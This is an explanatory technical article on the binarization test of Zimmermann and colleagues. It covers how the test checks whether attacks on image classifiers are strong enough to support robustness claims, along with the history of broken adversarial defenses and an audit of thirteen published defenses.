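# The Binarization Test of Zimmermann et al. for Weak Adversarial Robustness Evaluations

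## Why published claims of robustness kept failing, 2013 to 2022

The binarization test checks whether an attack on an image classifier is strong enough to support a claim that the classifier is robust. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) introduced the test and applied it to thirteen published defenses. For eleven of them, the attack used in the defense's original evaluation failed the test.

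### Adversarial examples and robust accuracy

In 2013 Battista Biggio, Christian Szegedy and their respective co-authors showed that small, deliberately chosen changes to a picture's pixels can make a neural network misclassify it, even when the network classified the original correctly and the two look the same to a person. An input changed in this way, within a stated limit, is an *adversarial example*. The limit is usually a number ε, the most that any pixel value may differ from the original (in mathematical terms, a bound on the ℓ∞ norm). All images within the limit make up the *ε-ball* around the original. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small color pictures in ten classes, the usual ε is 8/255, or eight steps on a 255-step scale of pixel brightness. The limit is part of the *threat model*, the statement of what an attacker may do and know. Nearly all the work below assumes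 a "white-box" attacker, who has the classifier's architecture and weights.

A *defense* is a classifier, or an addition to one, that its authors claim resists adversarial examples. An *attack* is an algorithm that searches the ε-ball for one. The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which begins at a random point of the ball and repeats the step

$$x_{i+1} = \mathrm{Proj}\big(x_i + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_i, y))\big).$$

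Here y is the correct class and L is a loss function, whose value grows as the classifier's output moves away from y. The gradient gives the direction of change that raises the loss for each pixel value. The attack moves every pixel value by α in that direction, and Proj returns any value that has left the ε-ball to its edge. After ten to several thousand steps, the attack has either found an image that the classifier gets wrong or failed.

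*Robust accuracy* is the share of test images that the classifier still gets right after the attack. Computing the share it gets right at every point of the ball is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020, *RobustBench*), so evaluations report accuracy under a particular attack instead. This is an upper bound on the true share, because the adversarial examples the attack finds are real and it may have missed others. A published figure of 60% therefore means that the true share is at most 60%, and how far below 60% it lies depends on the attack.

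When an attack finds nothing for most of the test images, the classifier may be robust, or the attack may be too weak to find adversarial examples that exist. Both cases produce the same measured robust accuracy, and the people who built the defense usually choose the attack. Zimmermann and colleagues compare an evaluation to a proof that something is impossible, since it has to rule out every attack. A reader can reject a proof by pointing to a faulty line, without disproving the theorem. Readers of defense papers could rarely do this, and had to build a stronger attack and produce the adversarial examples to refute a claim.

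### The re-evaluations

A small group of researchers did this repeatedly. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten methods, from seven papers, for detecting and rejecting adversarial examples. Six performed much worse than their authors had believed, even against a generic attack that ignored the detector. One detector, which took its input from the network's inner layers, caught 99% of the examples that simple attacks produced. Against a stronger attack, the best version that Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81%, while also flagging 28% of clean images. They then tailored an attack to each method and found that five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

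The choice of loss function decided most of these cases. One detector ran the network many times with randomly chosen neurons switched off and rejected images whose outputs varied too much. It still caught 60% of the adversarial examples from Carlini and Wagner's first tailored attack. The attack did badly because its loss included a term that the detector computed from class probabilities. These probabilities range over several orders of magnitude, and gradient descent could not balance the term against the others. An attack with a differently built loss got past the detector. If Carlini and Wagner had stopped after their first attack, the detector would have seemed to withstand a white-box attack.

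A year later, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defenses from the ICLR 2018 conference that claimed white-box robustness without a formal proof. Seven appeared robust because of *gradient masking*, in which a defense makes its gradients useless to an attack without removing the adversarial examples. Athalye et al. call masking "obfuscated gradients" when it follows from a defense's design, and they distinguish three forms.

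- *Shattered gradients* arise when some operation in the defense has no derivative, or a numerically wrong one. The remedy, Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), runs the defense unchanged in the forward direction and substitutes a smooth approximation when computing the gradient.
- *Stochastic gradients* arise when the defense makes random choices at each run, so that a single gradient says little about the next run. The remedy, Expectation over Transformation (EOT), averages the gradient over many random draws.
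- *Vanishing or exploding gradients* arise when the defense passes its input through a long chain of computations. Rewriting the problem in other variables, or BPDA again, gets around them.

They used these tools to break six of the seven defenses completely and the seventh partially. Four of the cases show how large the errors were.

| Defense | Obstacle to the gradient | Reported accuracy under attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
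|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training (CIFAR-10) | Pixel values become discrete codes | 80% | 30% |
| Input transformations such as image quilting (ImageNet) | Random processing without a derivative | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding (ImageNet) | A fresh random transformation for each input | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend (CIFAR-10) | A long chain of generative-model steps | 46% | 9% |

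"Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization", which proposed the resizing defense, dismissed an attack over a larger set of random choices as "computationally impossible", but EOT needed only a sample of those choices. The thermometer result is worse than its row suggests. Adversarial training without the encoding reached 47% at the same ε, so adding the encoding had lowered robustness.

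Athalye and colleagues also listed five signs of masked gradients: one-step attacks beat iterative ones; black-box attacks, which use no gradients, beat white-box attacks; attacks with no limit on the perturbation succeed less than 100% of the time; random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss; and a larger ε does not raise the success rate. Each of these is impossible, or nearly so, if the attack is working properly.

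Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) turned these lessons into guidelines in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. They asked researchers to state a precise threat model and to try an *adaptive attack*, one designed to break the particular defense being tested. Their long checklist included doubling the number of attack steps to confirm that the result does not change, trying attacks that need no gradient, and releasing the code. Releasing code mattered because re-implementing the defenses for the 2018 study had taken five times longer than attacking them. They estimated that only one paper re-evaluated old defenses for every ten that proposed new ones. They called their own list "neither necessary nor sufficient" and expected that some worthless defenses would satisfy all of it.

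Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) reported in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of defenses published with an adaptive attack rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They still substantially lowered the accuracy of all thirteen defenses they took from leading conferences, a set that only partly overlaps with the thirteen in the 2022 audit. Existing techniques were enough, whereas attackers in 2018 had needed new ones, and Tramèr and colleagues called the problem "methodological rather than technical".

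The mistakes that Tramèr and colleagues describe are mostly errors of judgment. Some authors reused an adaptive attack that had broken an earlier defense without adapting it to their own. Others left a preprocessing step out of the attack or ran too few iterations. Some optimized a loss that was such a poor proxy for misclassification that even a perfect optimizer could have failed to find an adversarial example. Several trained their models on adversarial examples from a weak attack, which left the models less robust than plain adversarial training would have. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, since no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defenses.

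Published claims of robustness were still failing in 2022, the year of the binarization test. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) re-evaluated nine defenses that run an optimization for each new input, either to clean the image or to adjust the network. The reported robust accuracy was too high for all nine. In one case it was 51%, while the re-evaluation found 3.7%. Four of the defenses made the underlying classifier less robust.

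### What held up

Two families of defense held up during these years. *Adversarial training* generates adversarial examples during training, usually with PGD, and teaches the network to classify them correctly. In the 2018 study, the version by Aleksander Madry and co-authors was one of the two defenses that showed no obfuscated gradients, and the new attacks did not invalidate its claims. The method has since improved a good deal, but it lowers accuracy on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models with ordinary classifiers. The most robust CIFAR-10 model at ε = 8/255 classifies 75.28% of images correctly under attack. It classifies 93.6% of unaltered images correctly, 5.9 points below the best ordinary model.

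*Certified defenses* come with a proof that, for a given image, the ε-ball contains no adversarial example. These proofs give a lower bound on robust accuracy that no stronger attack can break. But they cover only the images that have been checked, and in 2022 Zimmermann and colleagues still rated certified methods as less robust than adversarial training. Anyone who wanted more robustness than a proof could guarantee had to rely on an attack to measure it.

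### Remedies available by 2022

One response was to test defenses with a standard set of attacks instead of letting researchers choose the attacks for their own defenses. AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks that needs no manual tuning: two versions of PGD with automatic step sizes and different loss functions, an attack called FAB that looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's prediction, and the Square Attack, which uses no gradients. Each attack runs only on the images that the model still classifies correctly after the previous ones. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, applies AutoAttack to every model it admits and also accepts results from stronger attacks.

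The leaderboard's reliability depends on what it leaves out. Croce and colleagues exclude classifiers with zero gradients, classifiers that make random choices, and classifiers that run an optimization loop for each input, because no standard attack had proved dependable on them. These exclusions correspond closely to the three forms of obfuscated gradients. The rule is sensible for a leaderboard, but researchers can still run AutoAttack on an excluded defense and get a misleadingly high robust accuracy. This happened with one of the nine test-time defenses, which was built on top of a classifier already trained to be robust. Its evaluation attacked that classifier with AutoAttack and transferred the resulting images to the full defense. AutoAttack returns the original image when it finds no adversarial example, and it often finds none against such a robust classifier, so most of the "attacked"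 images were clean. On 1,000 test images, this procedure gave a robust accuracy of 60.9%. A transfer attack without the flaw gave 52.2%, slightly less than the classifier achieved without the defense.

Authors began to treat the list of five warning signs as a sufficient test, concluding that their defense did not mask gradients if it showed none of them. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, found a counterexample in Parametric Noise Injection, a defense that adds random noise of learned strength inside the network and shows none of the five signs. They trained a network on 100 ImageNet classes at ε = 4/255. Its accuracy under PGD was 50.9% without the noise and 60.6% with noise on the weights. When the attack averaged its gradient over 25 draws of the noise (EOT), the noisy network's accuracy dropped to 44.5%, which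 showed that the gain had come from masking. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding EOT to the checklist but concede that this may still miss some cases. Athalye and colleagues had given the same warning about the original five signs.

The most systematic remedy came from Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, who monitor a gradient-based attack while it runs. Six indicators each correspond to a known fault and most come with a repair:

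- the gradient is zero or cannot be computed;
- the loss fluctuates by 10% or more among 100 points very close to the image;
- the attack passes through an adversarial example but returns a later point that is not one;
- the loss is still improving noticeably in the last ten steps;
- the attack succeeds on a stand-in model but not on the defense;
- the attack fails even with no limit on the perturbation.

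The third fault affected the PGD code in the four most widely used attack libraries. On defenses already known to be broken, the indicators flagged the faults and the matching repairs worked. One ensemble defense, originally evaluated with ten PGD steps, fell from 48% robust accuracy to 0% with a hundred. The experiments also showed a limit of automatic attacks. Against a defense with a deliberately noisy loss, the two PGD variants from AutoAttack reduced robust accuracy only to 35% and 28%, while the repaired attack reduced it to 9%.

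However, an indicator that fires does not show how wrong the reported accuracy is. The sixth indicator also fired for six well-regarded models, most of them from RobustBench, and Pintor and colleagues call those evaluations unreliable without showing that the accuracies are far off. They also warn that a stronger attack may exist even when no indicator fires, just as software can pass its tests and still contain bugs. The indicators apply only to gradient-based attacks.

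All of these checks are passive because they look for symptoms of a failed attack on a defense whose true robustness is unknown. If no symptom appears, it is still unclear whether the defense is robust or the attack is too weak. The check with no limit on the perturbation comes closest to resolving this, because adversarial examples certainly exist when the attack is free to turn the picture into one of another class. But an attack can pass that check and still miss every adversarial example inside the ε-ball. The 2019 guidelines contain another precedent, a brief recommendation that anyone who invents an attack should try it on models built to be insecure. Success on such a model does not show whether the attack works on the particular defense under evaluation. Zimmermann and colleagues call their test active because it plants an adversarial example inside the ε-ball of a modified copy of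 that defense, so an attack that finds none has certainly failed.

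## The 2022 proposal: how the binarization test works

Zimmermann and colleagues argue that the burden of proof lies with those who claim a defense is robust, and they compare a robustness evaluation to a mathematical proof. Their example is a purported proof that P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. One faulty step is enough to reject the proof, because a conjecture counts as unproven until someone gives a valid proof. Similarly, readers should assume that a defense is not robust until the evaluation gives them good reason to believe otherwise. A critic who finds a flaw in the evaluation therefore does not also have to break the defense.

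Such a flaw does not show whether the classifier is robust. The analogy with proofs is weaker in the other direction, because an attack with no known fault may still miss adversarial examples, whereas a proof without errors establishes its theorem.

To expose flaws in the evaluation, the evaluator builds a copy of the defense that is certain to be vulnerable but is otherwise as similar to the original as possible. The evaluator then runs the attack on the copy and needs to record only whether it finds an adversarial example. The test therefore also works for attacks that don't use gradients, which most of the passive checks do not cover.

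Shan and co-authors had already planted adversarial examples in 2020 as "honeypots", bait that was supposed to make attacks easy to detect. Later attacks broke that defense, which is one of the thirteen in the 2022 audit.

### Building the vulnerable classifier

The test treats a network as two parts. The *feature extractor* is every layer except the last, and the *readout* is the last layer, which turns the features into a class decision. In an ordinary network the readout is linear, so each class score is a weighted sum of the features. For each test image, the evaluator keeps the feature extractor and replaces the readout with a new one.

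For an image $x_c$, the evaluator first draws two sets of randomly perturbed copies:

$$\mathcal{X}_{\mathrm{inner}} = \{x_c\} \cup \{\hat{x}_1, \dots, \hat{x}_{N_i}\} \quad \text{with } 0 < d(x_c, \hat{x}_k) < \xi\varepsilon,$$

$$\mathcal{X}_{\mathrm{boundary}} = \{\hat{x}'_1, \dots, \hat{x}'_{N_b}\} \quad \text{with } d(x_c, \hat{x}'_k) = \varepsilon.$$

Here d is the largest difference in any pixel value. The inner samples come from inside the ε-ball and the boundary samples from its surface. ξ, a number between 0 and 1, controls the gap between the two sets. A smaller ξ widens the gap, which makes the sets easier to tell apart. In the audit the gap was 5% of ε.

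The unchanged feature extractor then converts every sample into features. The evaluator trains a new two-class linear readout on these features, with inner samples labeled 0 and boundary samples labeled 1. The feature extractor and the new readout together form the modified classifier.

The new readout must classify all the samples correctly, which means that the modified classifier puts the original image in class 0 and every boundary sample in class 1. Each boundary sample lies exactly ε away from the original, which the threat model allows, so it is an adversarial example for the modified classifier. This holds for any feature extractor, however robust the original defense is. The two classes are unrelated to what the picture shows. A boundary sample made from a photograph of a cat still looks like the same cat, and it is adversarial only in the formal sense that the classifier's decision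 changes within the ε-ball.

Sometimes no linear readout can separate the samples. With a single boundary sample, this happens exactly when its feature vector is a weighted average of the inner samples' feature vectors. An adversarial example is then no longer guaranteed to exist, so the evaluator skips the image. Zimmermann and colleagues had to skip only a few images, all with one defense by Pang and co-authors that processes its input randomly, and they attribute the problem to that randomness.

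Before the attack, the evaluator rescales the new readout's weights so that its raw class scores (its *logits*) cover the same range as the original ones. Some weak attacks fail merely because a network's logits are very large or very small, so a readout with a different range could make the attack easier or harder than it is on the original defense.

The evaluator now runs the original attack on the modified classifier and records whether it finds any image in the ε-ball that the classifier assigns to class 1, which need not be the planted sample. The attack should be the one used in the defense's original evaluation, including any bugs, so Zimmermann and colleagues used each defense's own code and made only minimal changes to insert the test. The *test score* is the share of modified classifiers on which the attack succeeds, and the pass mark is 0.95.

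A high score means little if random guessing would also have succeeded. The evaluator therefore tries random points in the ε-ball on each modified classifier, about as many as the attack's queries to the model (N points for N-step PGD). The share of classifiers on which at least one guess succeeds is the *random attack success rate* (R-ASR). Under the ℓ∞ norm, the ε-ball is a cube with one dimension per pixel value, and at its corners every pixel value has changed by exactly ε. The audit used 400 guesses per image, half of them at corners, because guesses there succeeded more often and showed more realistically how easy the test was.

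### An illustration with 3,072 pixel values

A simplified case, which is not in the paper, shows why the test separates working attacks from broken ones. Suppose the feature extractor returns the image unchanged, so the features are the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 picture (32 × 32 pixels in three colors). An attacked image is $x_c + \delta$, where no entry of δ exceeds ε in absolute value. The evaluator places one boundary sample at the corner δ = εs, where s is a list of 3,072 random signs. A linear readout with weights w and threshold b assigns class 1 whenever w·δ > b.

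A single signed gradient step is enough to break this classifier. The gradient of the score is w at every point, so a step of size ε from the original image leads to δ = ε sign(w). No other point of the cube has a higher score:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} w \cdot \delta \;=\; w \cdot \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w) \;=\; \varepsilon \sum_j |w_j|.$$

If any point of the cube belongs to class 1, this one does too. This holds for every linear readout, however close its decision boundary is to the planted corner.

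Random guessing fares very differently. Take the readout whose weights are the signs s themselves, and divide its score by the highest possible value, so that the original image scores 0 and the planted corner scores 1. A random corner's score is then the average of 3,072 independent values of +1 or −1. Such an average is almost always close to zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.018. If the decision boundary lies halfway, at 0.5, Hoeffding's inequality (a standard bound on how far such averages stray) limits the chance that a guess succeeds to

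$$e^{-3072 \times 0.5^2 / 2} = e^{-384} \approx 10^{-167}.$$

Several hundred guesses make no practical difference to this.

An attack with corrupted gradients does no better than guessing. Suppose a defense first rounds every pixel to the nearest of the 256 brightness levels. With ε = 8/255, rounding does not change the planted corner, so it remains an adversarial example. But the derivative of rounding is zero almost everywhere, so PGD never leaves its starting point. If a defense instead gives the gradient random signs, a step of size ε from the original image leads to a random corner, which is just another guess.

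Real feature extractors are not linear, and a good attack on them may need many steps or get stuck. One step is therefore certain to succeed only in the simplified case, but the planted example still exists for real networks.

### Setting the hardness

Many readouts separate the inner from the boundary samples perfectly, but they place the decision boundary at different points between the two sets, which greatly affects the test. In the illustration, the highest score among 999 inner samples is about 0.03. A decision boundary at 0.035 would separate the sets, but roughly one random corner in forty scores higher than that, so 200 guesses at corners would succeed more than 99% of the time. Passing such a test would not show that an attack is effective. With the decision boundary at 0.5, random guesses would almost never succeed, while an attack with a working gradient still would.

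The parameter κ sets this position. Zimmermann and colleagues ambiguously describe κ as a ratio of distances in feature space, but they state that a larger κ moves the decision boundary closer to the boundary sample. This fits best if κ measures how far the decision boundary lies along the way from the closest inner sample to the boundary sample. The audit used κ = 0.999 for every defense. With this value, a corner in the illustration would count as adversarial only if at least 3,071 of its 3,072 signs matched those of the planted corner.

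The test also becomes harder with more inner samples, because the readout learns to put more of the ball in class 0, and easier with more boundary samples, because they add planted adversarial examples. For most defenses, the audit used 999 inner samples and one boundary sample, which was drawn from a corner to make the test harder still. It used 9,999 inner samples for one defense and ten boundary samples for another.

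A test that is too hard is also misleading, because adversarial examples may be harder to find in the modified classifier than in the original defense, so that even a strong attack fails. Zimmermann and colleagues show the effect of κ on a defense by Mustafa and co-authors, using three attacks of known quality. The PGD attack from the original evaluation reduced the defense's robust accuracy to 32.32%, AutoPGD (AutoAttack's version of PGD) to 8.16%, and FAB (another AutoAttack component) to 0.71%. As κ increased, the R-ASR and the scores of both PGD attacks fell, while FAB kept a perfect score.

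FAB kept finding adversarial examples at every setting, so the lower scores of the other two attacks cannot be due to an impossibly hard test. One of them, AutoPGD, had already removed most of the defense's claimed robustness, yet the harder settings still showed that it was suboptimal. These results come from a single defense, so they cannot show which value of κ is right for others.

For general use, Zimmermann et al. recommend starting with the hardest configuration, because they consider overestimating an attack more dangerous than underestimating it. The evaluator then eases the configuration until the attack reaches a nearly perfect score. If no configuration gives such a score, the attack fails the test. Otherwise, the evaluator compares the score with the R-ASR. A large gap counts as a pass, while a small or negative gap is strong evidence that the attack performs poorly.

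Easing the test until the attack passes weakens it, and the comparison with random guessing only partly makes up for this. The R-ASR rules out trivially easy tests, but a mediocre attack can still be far better than guessing. For example, a one-step attack on the illustrative classifier that gets 60% of the signs right reaches a score of about 0.2, so it fails if the decision boundary lies at 0.5 and passes if it lies at 0.1. At 0.1, the chance that even one of 400 random guesses succeeds is still below 1 in 10,000. The evaluator would see a perfect test result and an R-ASR of nearly zero, and would accept an attack whose gradients have the wrong sign for 40% of pixel values.

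Easing the test is still reasonable, because nobody knows in advance which setting a strong attack can pass on a given feature extractor. But a test score is hard to interpret without κ and the sample numbers, and two attacks are comparable only at the same setting. The recommended procedure also does not specify how large the gap has to be. The audit avoided most of these problems by holding κ constant and choosing settings meant to keep random guessing from succeeding.

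### Defenses with a detector

Some defenses add a detector that rejects suspicious images. An attack on such a defense has to change the classifier's decision and get past the detector. Zimmermann and colleagues use two versions of the test to check that the attack does both.

In the *regular test*, the planted example has to be one that the detector accepts. The evaluator redraws each boundary sample until the detector lets it through, and leaves the detector itself alone because retraining it could be difficult. Some attacks also need a reference image, an accepted picture of another class whose features they try to imitate. For these the evaluator draws a third set of samples from outside the ε-ball,

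$$\mathcal{X}_{\mathrm{ref}} = \{\hat{x}''_1, \dots, \hat{x}''_{N_r}\} \quad \text{with } d(x_c, \hat{x}''_k) = \eta\varepsilon \text{ and } \eta > 1,$$

again keeping only those that the detector accepts, and trains the readout to put them in class 1 along with the boundary samples. In the audit η was 1.75. The reference samples lie too far from the original to count as adversarial examples themselves.

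An attack that ignores the detector may pass the regular test, because the detector's designers tuned it for the original classification task and it may rarely reject anything in the artificial task of separating inner from boundary samples. The *inverted test* catches such attacks by reversing the detector's decision. The planted example is now one that the detector flags, and the attack has to find a flagged adversarial example. Such examples should exist, since a detector that flagged no adversarial examples would provide no protection.

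An attack must pass both the regular and the inverted test because an attack that ignores the detector could still pass one of them. Suppose the detector flags a share q of the images that such an attack returns. The attack can then score at most 1 − q on the regular test and, if q is about the same in the inverted test, at most q there. At least one of these scores is therefore no higher than about one half, well below the pass mark. An attack that uses the detector's output can aim for accepted images in the regular test and flagged images in the inverted one. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore take a pass on only one test as a sign that the attack targets the classifier alone.

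### Scope of the test

The test is easiest to construct for networks with a linear readout. For other defenses, the new two-class readout should work the same way as the original. One defense in the audit combines several readouts, so Zimmermann and colleagues trained several two-class readouts for it. Another maps each image to a point in feature space and picks the class whose fixed prototype is nearest. For that defense, they assigned one prototype to the inner samples and one to the boundary samples, then retrained the linear layer that maps features to prototypes. They think a similar adaptation is feasible for classifiers that decide by an image's nearest neighbors, but may be harder or even impossible for classifiers that compare how likely an image is under a generative model of each class.

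Randomized defenses cause a different problem, because the readout's perfect accuracy holds only for the features the network computed in one run. In another run, the same boundary sample may have slightly different features and fall into class 0, especially if κ puts the decision boundary very close to it. The planted example then exists only in some runs, and an attack may miss it by chance.

For defenses that the construction does fit, Zimmermann and colleagues call the test a necessary condition. An attack that fails it will most likely overestimate the defense's robustness, because it missed adversarial examples in a close copy of that defense. An attack that passes has found an example near one artificial decision boundary, but the original classifier's adversarial examples may be harder to reach. On their project page, the researchers describe a pass as "compelling evidence" that an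 attack is strong enough, which a necessary condition cannot support. When they describe the tuning procedure in the paper, they conclude only that an attack that passes might be powerful enough. They do not offer the test as a universal standard, and they ask researchers who propose unusual defenses to design active tests that fit their own claims.

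## The audit of thirteen published defenses

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to ten classifiers and three detectors that other researchers had proposed between 2018 and 2021. Later attacks had already broken eleven of the thirteen. The two still unbroken were the training method from *Adversarial Robustness without Adversarial Training* (Sarkar et al., 2021) and the detector from *ML-LOO* (Yang et al., 2019).

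The audit ran each defense with its authors' code and settings on 512 randomly chosen CIFAR-10 test images. The limit ε was 8/255 for every defense except that of Shan and co-authors, who used 0.01 (about 2.5/255). The test usually used 999 inner samples, one boundary sample and 400 random guesses per image. The detectors were set to reject 5% of clean images, and the lower of their two test scores counted. To reach the pass mark of 0.95, an attack could fail on at most 25 of the 512 images. Because every image needs its own readout and attack, the experiments took about 2,500 GPU hours, or roughly 190 per defense.

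Zimmermann and colleagues ran the test on each defense twice, once with the attack from its original evaluation and once with an improved attack. For the eleven broken defenses, they used attacks that had already succeeded against them, and for the other two they built the improved attacks themselves. Every improved attack lowered robust accuracy by at least 12 percentage points, so they could compare a weak and a better evaluation of each defense.

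| Defense | Idea | Venue | Original evaluation | Improved attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buckman and colleagues | Turns pixel values into discrete "thermometer" codes | ICLR 2018 | Fails | Passes |
| Xiao and colleagues | Keeps only the largest outputs of each layer | ICLR 2020 | Fails | Passes |
| Sarkar and colleagues | Trains the network to rely on the object's pixels | NeurIPS 2021 | Fails | Passes |
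| Verma and Swami | Combines networks that each predict part of a code for the class | NeurIPS 2019 | Fails | Passes |
| Pang and colleagues (prototypes) | Picks the class with the nearest prototype in feature space | ICLR 2020 | Fails | Passes |
| Roth and colleagues | Detector: compares class scores with and without noise | ICML 2019 | Fails | Passes |
| Yang and colleagues | Detector: measures the spread of the pixels' contributions | AAAI 2020 | Fails | Passes |
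| Pang and colleagues (mixup) | Averages over mixtures of the input with other images | ICLR 2020 | Fails | Fails |
| Mustafa and colleagues | Keeps the classes apart in the hidden layers | ICCV 2019 | Fails | Fails |
| Zhang and Xu | Trains on adversarial interpolations between images | None given | Fails | Fails |
| Shan and colleagues | Detector: looks for signs that an attack took planted bait | CCS 2020 | Fails | Fails |
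| Sen and colleagues | Takes a majority vote of networks with different numerical precision | ICLR 2020 | Passes | Passes |
| Zhang and Wang | Adversarial training that scatters the images' features | NeurIPS 2019 | Passes | Passes |

Zimmermann and colleagues describe all thirteen defenses as peer-reviewed and published, but their reference list supports this for only eleven. It lists Sarkar and colleagues' paper as a preprint, though the work appeared at NeurIPS 2021 under a different title. It lists Zhang and Xu's paper with no venue, only a link to OpenReview, which also hosts rejected papers. Without Zhang and Xu's defense, the test would have flagged ten of twelve evaluations instead of eleven of thirteen.

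### What was wrong with the flagged evaluations

A low test score shows that an attack is weak but not why. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues had already found why the attacks in several of the flagged evaluations were weak, and the reasons differ a good deal.

The defense by Xiao et al. sets all but the largest outputs of each layer to zero. A tiny change to the image can change which outputs are kept, so the loss stays almost flat and then jumps. The gradient at any one point does not help predict the next jump. The original evaluation reported 50.0% robust accuracy for an adversarially trained version. Tramèr et al. averaged the gradient over 20,000 random perturbations at every step, and the accuracy fell to 0.16%.

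In Verma and Swami's ensemble, the code took a logarithm of the networks' outputs before computing class probabilities, and the attack's loss function then took another, which made the gradients numerically unstable. The defense kept nearly 40% accuracy at ε = 0.5, which was a warning sign because that limit allows an attacker to turn every picture into the same uniform gray. Tramèr and colleagues removed the unstable operations, changed the loss and restarted the attack several times, which reduced accuracy at the usual ε from 57% to under 5%.

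The prototype defense by Pang and co-authors had usable gradients, but the attack used the wrong loss. The defense's class scores are negative distances to the prototypes, typically close to 0 for the winning class and around −200 for the others, and the standard loss is hard to optimize with gaps that large. An attack that moved the image's features toward another class's prototype cut accuracy from 24% to under 0.5%.

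Roth et al.'s detector adds noise to an image and checks how the class scores change. Ordinary PGD makes the classifier abnormally confident in the wrong class, which the detector flags. Tramèr et al. instead designed the attack to match the class scores of a normal image from another class, averaged over the noise. This reduced the detection rate from the 71.4% reported in the original paper to zero.

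The binarization test flagged all four evaluations without using any of this knowledge. A checklist would have needed a separate item for each fault, and whoever wrote it would have had to anticipate it.

### Two new breaks

The defenses by Sarkar and Yang are the most informative cases, because here the test result came before the break.

Sarkar and colleagues wanted to avoid the repeated attack steps that make adversarial training slow. They had noticed that robust networks tend to base their decisions on the pixels of the object in the picture, so they trained a network to do this and confined the training perturbations to those pixels. They reported better accuracy than all competing methods on both clean and attacked images, across three datasets and many popular attacks.

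The original attack scored 0.04 on the binarization test. It found an adversarial example for only about 20 of the 512 modified classifiers, although every classifier had at least one. Zimmermann and colleagues then found an error in how the evaluation code handled batch normalization. Batch normalization layers rescale a network's internal values by their mean and variance. During training, they compute these statistics from the images being processed, and afterwards they should use fixed, stored values. The evaluation code had not frozen these statistics, so the network's behavior changed while the attack was running.

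Zimmermann and colleagues froze the batch normalization statistics and raised the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75. The corrected attack got a perfect test score and reduced the defense's robust accuracy to at most 1%, from the 60.15% originally reported. The audit does not show how much of the drop came from each change. The batch normalization error was in the code around the attack, not in PGD itself, which is a reason to test the evaluation as it was run.

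Yang and colleagues built their detector on a different observation, that pixels' contributions to a prediction are more widely spread in adversarial examples than in normal images. They measured a pixel's contribution by setting it to zero and recording how much the probability of the predicted class changed. The detector measures the spread at the output and at neurons in the middle layers, then combines the measurements using a simple statistical model trained on clean and adversarial images. When set to reject 5% of clean images, it caught 98% to 99% of PGD examples on CIFAR-10. It also did well against five other standard attacks.

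None of these attacks took the detector into account. Yang and colleagues knew the danger, since they had criticized an earlier detector because an attacker could fool it and the classifier at the same time. On the binarization test, the attack from their own evaluation scored 0.26 in the regular version, where it must avoid detection, and 0.63 in the inverted version, where it must trigger the detector. The total of 0.89 is consistent with an attack that ignores the detector, which should score no more than about 1 across the two versions.

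Zimmermann and colleagues replaced the original attack with a version of PGD designed both to fool the classifier and to make the image's features resemble those of a normal picture. Matching normal features is a common way to get past detectors, because statistics computed from the features then tend to look normal too. The new attack scored 0.99 on the binarization test, and the defense's robust accuracy fell from 99% to below 12%.

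In both cases a low score correctly predicted that the defense would break. Two cases are a small sample, but they are the only ones in the audit where nobody knew the outcome in advance.

### Weak evaluations that passed

The test missed the weak evaluation by Sen and co-authors because the attack itself worked. Their code used it to move each image away from the class the network had predicted, when it should have used the true class. If the network already misclassifies an image, this can make the prediction correct.

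Suppose a classifier gets 80 of 100 clean images right and has no robustness. An attack on the predicted labels makes all 80 wrong, but it also changes the predictions for the other 20. If ten of those become correct, the evaluation reports 10% robust accuracy instead of zero.

This mistake has no effect in the binarization test. Each modified classifier classifies the original image correctly by construction, so the predicted and true labels always match, and the attack got a perfect score. Zimmermann and colleagues compare the test to a software "unit test", which checks one component on its own. The fault here was an "integration bug", a working component called with the wrong input. Switching to the true label reduced robust accuracy drastically. In the 2020 re-evaluation, Tramèr and colleagues had reduced it to 1.5% at ε = 0.031, whereas the original paper reported 13.5% at the much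 larger ε = 0.1.

The defense by Zhang and Wang raised a different problem, because the test was too easy. Random guessing succeeded on more than 75% of the modified classifiers, even though the audit used 9,999 inner samples for this defense. Zimmermann and colleagues suspect that using many more inner samples might make the test hard enough.

Adding more inner samples may not be enough, depending on why guessing works so well, which the audit does not examine. The inner samples come from all over the inside of the ε-ball, where a typical pixel value changes by about half ε. The planted example lies at a corner, where every value changes by the full ε. If the network's features mostly reflect the strength of the noise and not its exact pattern, any corner will resemble the planted one, and random guesses at corners will succeed. More inner samples of the same kind would not change this,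 but inner samples with stronger noise might.

Counting this case as a pass is also questionable. Under the paper's procedure, an attack passes only if it does much better than random guessing, and here the difference can be at most 0.25. "Inconclusive" would be a better label. The evaluator can at least see this problem in the R-ASR, while nothing in the test output shows the mistake by Sen and co-authors.

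### Improved attacks that failed

The paper's abstract states that the original evaluations of eleven defenses fail the test, "while stronger attacks that break these defenses pass it". This is true of seven of the eleven. For the other four, the improved attack scored higher than the original but stayed below 0.95. The body of the paper reports this and attributes it to the attacks being good enough to break the defense but still not optimal.

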